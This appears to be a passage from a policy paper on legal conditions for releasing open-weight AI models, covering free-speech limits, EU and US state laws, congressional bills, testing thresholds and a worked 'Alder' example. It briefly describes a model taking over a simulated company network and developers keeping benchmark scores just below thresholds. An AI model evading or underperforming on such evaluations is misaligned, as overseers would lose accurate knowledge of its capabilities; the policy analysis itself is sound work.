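A short restraint while a judge considers the case is compatible with the film decision, and it is essential for open weights. If the developer won and published the weights that afternoon, the government's appeal would be pointless, so officials would ask for another hold during every appeal. A developer could win in the first court and still wait months to publish unless Congress also set a deadline for the appeal.

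The film decision's burden of proof is harder to reconcile with some safety proposals. Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a model is safe before they release it openly, while the film decision requires the government to show that it may stop publication. Current tests can reveal a danger but can't prove its absence, so who bears the burden would decide many cases. If weights count as speech, a law that makes developers prove safety would be especially vulnerable to challenge. It would be easier to defend a law that requires developers to submit to a test and then makes the government prove what the test found.

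Even if weights are not speech, a developer would still have some protection from officials who use a test to punish it for its views. Anthropic won its injunction against the Pentagon on those grounds. A company that claims retaliation has to show why the government acted, which is much easier when officials have published a threshold and written down their reasons, because a judge can then ask why a model failed despite scoring below the threshold.

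## How a release condition could be written

A court can hold officials to a threshold only if lawmakers have decided what it measures, which models must meet it and what happens to a model that doesn't. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have made some of these choices, but none of their laws appears to make a developer wait for a government test before publishing a model's weights. At least two bills in Congress would impose that requirement.

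### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. As Tse and colleagues note, developers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections, even if they give the weights away.

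The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

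A withdrawal order would achieve little once a model's weights are public. The Commission could act before release, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold. But the Act does not require them to wait for the Commission to evaluate the model, so they could publish the weights first.

European rules define the duties of people who modify a model more precisely than the American bills do. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough guide is whether the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $14 million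 at $2 per chip-hour, so a five-person startup would rarely reach the threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and explain what part outside evaluators played. Publishing weights counts as a release, because the law covers making a model available for others to modify or copy. But no state official tests the model, and the law does not forbid releasing a dangerous one.

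A company can restrict itself, however, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Suppose a company promised in its framework to withhold the weights of any model that helps novices make a biological weapon. If it released the weights of such a model anyway, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company could avoid the penalty by weakening its framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

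New York came closer to a release condition. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it left developers to judge that risk themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

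Illinois's SB 315 appears to be a law of the same kind. Saxena reports that Representative Trahan's office groups Illinois with California and New York as states whose frontier safety laws her federal bill would replace with national rules. There is no sign that SB 315 makes release depend on a government test.

### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part in the testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and the bill's definition of deployment explicitly includes open-source release. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

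The bill does not set a passing score. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it had found, and a developer that had cooperated fully could apparently publish the weights immediately afterward, even if the report was alarming. The sponsors mainly wanted evidence for Congress. Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

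The daily fine also suits open weights poorly, because a company cannot undo their release. A company that deployed an untested closed model could end its violation by switching the model off, but it is unclear whether one that published untested weights would stop owing the fine once it joined the program.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A later draft on Sen. Blackburn's website may be a successor, since it contains a title with matching section headings, including an obligation to participate and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program."

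Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a stronger draft bill that would let the government block certain advanced models it judges unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). In mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Thune's party loses its majority in January, so the talks may not continue in the same form.

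Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress that month for mandatory national rules based on capability, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates." Such a gate could require a developer only to take a test, or to pass it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill shows how much this difference matters.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose the risks they had assessed before each release and to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For three years, it would also have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's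 reworked version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, Lau and colleagues report. If that version passed, New York could restore the ban it dropped, and a developer might face a release condition in one state but no federal one.

The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in Congress, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). To avoid banning open weights, Congress would need to limit this duty to copies under the developer's control, as SB 1047 did.

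The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November, would make developers wait for an NSA review. Nine days later, three other House members outlined a bipartisan safety bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January will expire. Sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and could then add what the earlier texts left out.

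### Which models to cover

A computing threshold is the easiest condition to apply. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, so it can plan for a review, and officials can check the figure against what it spent on chips. But computing is a poor guide to danger. In October no Chinese model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to ChinaTalk. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would therefore have left out Kimi K3, which had already taken over a simulated company network. The bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution before it took effect.

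A benchmark score is closer to what officials care about. But a developer can keep its score just below the threshold on a public benchmark by leaving certain skills untrained, and a startup can't tell whether the law applies to it if the benchmark is secret, as it is under Order 14409. A third approach covers any model with a listed capability, such as being able to break into a defended network without human help. This follows the danger most closely, but a model has to be tested thoroughly before anyone knows whether it is covered.

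These approaches work better in sequence. Lawmakers could require a quick screening of any model that either took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train or scored within, say, 10 points of the best closed models on a published set of benchmarks. The benchmark test would catch capable models that were trained with less computing. Only models that scored high on the screening would go through the full evaluation, and only the full evaluation could lead to a restriction. The screening would delay a harmless model, such as one built for translation, by a day or two.

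Tse and colleagues also recommend matching the evaluation to how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models: the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit if it exceeds them, standard tests if it equals them, and simpler checks if it falls well below them. This saves effort, but open-weight models usually trail closed ones, so the most intensive evaluation would rarely happen. Lawmakers who adopt this system should therefore add a fixed level of capability above which the full evaluation always applies.

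### Submission, deadlines and the burden of proof

A developer may not finish the version it intends to publish until a few days before the launch. A law could require developers to submit a nearly finished model 60 days before publication and the final one 10 days before. Evaluators would do the slow work, such as retraining, on the earlier version and then check whether the final version scored much higher. A developer that made a large late improvement would have to wait longer to publish.

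Giving evaluators the weights creates another copy that someone could steal. Evaluators can avoid this by working on the developer's servers, though the developer might then see their secret test questions. A government laboratory with good security is probably better for the most sensitive tests. Access to training data would also let evaluators check a developer's claim to have filtered out dangerous biology data.

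Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives the department no deadline, so officials could delay a release indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more material. The American AI Security Act lets the developer publish if the NSA has not finished within 60 days. If an agency can evaluate two models at a time and needs 30 days for each pair, it can finish four models within that limit. If eight developers each submitted a model in the same week, the other four could be published untested. Developers who hoped to avoid a review would have a reason to submit at busy times.

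If the government misses its testing deadline, the law could let the developer start selling hosted access on day 60 but require it to keep the weights private for up to 30 more days. During that time, an accredited private evaluator could finish the test at the government's expense. After day 90, the developer could publish the weights unless a court ordered otherwise. A startup that planned to earn money from hosting would lose little from the extra month, while a nonprofit with no servers would lose more.

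The burden of proof matters most when a result is close to the threshold. If a model completes a simulated attack in 24 of 40 attempts, its true success rate is probably between 45 and 74 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, a government that had to prove the model was above it would fail, and so would a developer that had to prove the model was below it. If the model succeeded at the same rate in 200 attempts, the range would narrow to between 53 and 67 percent, and the government could prove its case. At the $46 per attempt that UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, 200 attempts would cost $9,200.

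The free-speech cases favor putting the burden of proof on the government, which has the resources to test a model enough times to meet that burden when the model is dangerous. The developer would still have to supply the model and any help the evaluators need. This arrangement works less well when evaluators suspect that a model could do better with tools nobody has built yet. The law could deal with that by setting the threshold below the level of capability officials fear, instead of letting them block a model on suspicion.

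### One model under three rules

Suppose a company wants to publish a model called Alder. Government evaluators have removed its refusals and given it good tools. Alder completes a simulated attack on a company network in 60 percent of attempts, and it solves 45 percent of a set of difficult laboratory problems that stand in for work on a dangerous virus. The best open-weight model already available scores 55 percent on the attack and 20 percent on the laboratory problems. The country could have one of three rules:

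- **Absolute threshold.** Nobody may publish a model that scores 50 percent or more in either field.
- **Relative threshold.** Nobody may publish a model that scores more than 10 points above the best open-weight model already available, in either field.
- **Absolute threshold with expiry.** The limit is 50 percent, but a restriction ends when another developer publishes a model that scores at least as high in the field where the restricted model failed.

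All of these rules would keep Alder private on the day of the test, but for different reasons. Alder fails the absolute threshold because of its hacking score. It passes the relative threshold on hacking, where it scores only 5 points above what attackers can already download, but fails on biology, where it scores 25 points above any available model.

Now suppose the company has also trained a version of Alder without the dangerous biology. It scores 25 percent on the laboratory problems, even after the evaluators have tried to restore what is missing, and still 60 percent on the attack. Six months later, a foreign company publishes a model that scores 62 percent on the attack and 25 percent on the laboratory problems. The results are:

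| | Absolute threshold | Relative threshold | Absolute threshold with expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alder, day of the test | Withhold, because of hacking | Withhold, because of biology | Withhold, because of hacking |
| Filtered Alder, day of the test | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
| Original Alder, after the foreign release | Withhold | Withhold, because of biology | Publish |
| Filtered Alder, after the foreign release | Withhold | Publish | Publish |
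| Main error the rule risks | Withholding a model when attackers already have an equal one | Allowing danger to grow in small steps, or blocking a large but tolerable improvement | Treating two models as equally dangerous because their scores match |

The absolute threshold is the simplest to understand and gives a company a target before it starts training. After the foreign release, though, it keeps both versions of Alder from honest users, while hackers can download the slightly better foreign model.

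The relative threshold avoids that waste but leads to two other mistakes. It lets the company publish the filtered version at once, although that version's success rate at hacking exceeds the absolute threshold. A series of models could climb from 55 to 65 to 75 percent without breaking the relative threshold. The relative threshold also blocks the original version because its biology score improved by a large amount, even though the score is within the absolute threshold.

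An expiry provision lets officials block a dangerous model while blocking it still does some good. But it also lets the least careful developer in the world decide when everyone else may publish. And it treats models with equal test scores as equally dangerous. If the foreign model needs 18 large chips and Alder runs on two desktop computers, releasing Alder would still give many criminals a capability they didn't have. A better rule would end the restriction only when a public model is about as capable and about as cheap to run.

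Comparing two models also requires more testing than comparing one model with a fixed threshold. To reliably tell a success rate of 60 percent from one of 55 percent, evaluators would need about 1,500 attempts with each model, far more than the 10 that the American and British testers gave Kimi K3. At $46 per attempt, 1,500 attempts would cost roughly $69,000 per model, which a government could afford.

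Drafters would also have to decide whether a leaked or illegally published model counts as available. If it counts, one company's illegal release would let its competitors release similar models, and a developer might arrange for a foreign partner to publish first. If it doesn't count, officials would keep blocking models that give attackers nothing new. The law could count any model that is easy to download, except one published by the restricted developer or its partners, and punish illegal publication separately.

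For hacking, the threshold with expiry makes the most sense, because officials can reduce its main error by testing more and checking what the rival model costs to run. The same reasoning holds in biology once an equal model is public, but a mistake there could kill far more people. Officials should therefore ask for stronger evidence that two models are equal before they lift a biology restriction. The rule should also treat the fields separately. If Alder had scored 55 percent in biology, the foreign model would have ended the restriction for hacking but not the one for biology.

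### After a failed test

A failed test could lead to restrictions or a delay instead of a refusal. In their November framework, Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, because its risk stays acceptable even with its safeguards removed. It releases a yellow model in stages or to a restricted group, and suspends the release of a red model until a new evaluation. The framework is voluntary and leaves the sorting to the developer, but a law could use the same categories and have an agency assign them.

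Staged release is the main alternative to refusal. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend it to developers as a way to reduce risk, along with independent audits and gradual increases in scale. They also recommend that developers set limits on acceptable risk and apply them when deciding whether to begin a major stage of development or deployment. In a comment that NTIA quoted, Barrett advised developers to offer secured or structured access first, and to release the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over "a sufficient time period."

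A law would have to replace "sufficient" with a number, such as 90 days of hosted access. During that time, the developer would learn how people get around the model's refusals and whether it causes accidents when it runs other software. Software companies could use the model to find flaws in their own products. But an attacker who plans to retrain the model will wait for the weights, so three months without incidents would be weak evidence of what will happen after publication. A good record from the hosted period shouldn't offset a failed test.

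Other responses suit particular findings:

- **A filtered version** makes sense when a model fails only in biology, as long as evaluators attack the filter before they approve it. Nobody has shown that it would work for hacking.
- **A fixed delay** suits a model that exploits flaws which software companies can repair within weeks.
- **Hosted access only** lets people use a model that is too dangerous to publish, though a small developer without servers would have to license the model to a company that has them.

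NTIA also raised the possibility that an agency could review and approve a model's license before the weights come out. A license can forbid hacking or military use, and a large company will usually obey it. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's license prohibited military use, but people connected with the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway. License terms are therefore a reasonable extra condition for a model that has passed the tests, but they offer almost no protection if a model that failed is released.

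The law should specify when any response ends. A restriction based on a model's hacking ability could last 90 days and be renewable only if officials showed that many important systems were still exposed. This would give the agency a reason to find out whether hospitals and utilities had patched their systems.

For a model that gives substantial help with a pandemic weapon, Congress could instead let the restriction continue until an equally capable model is public or the developer submits a safer version. It could also require the agency to justify the restriction again each year. A developer that asks for a new test without having changed anything should pay for the test.
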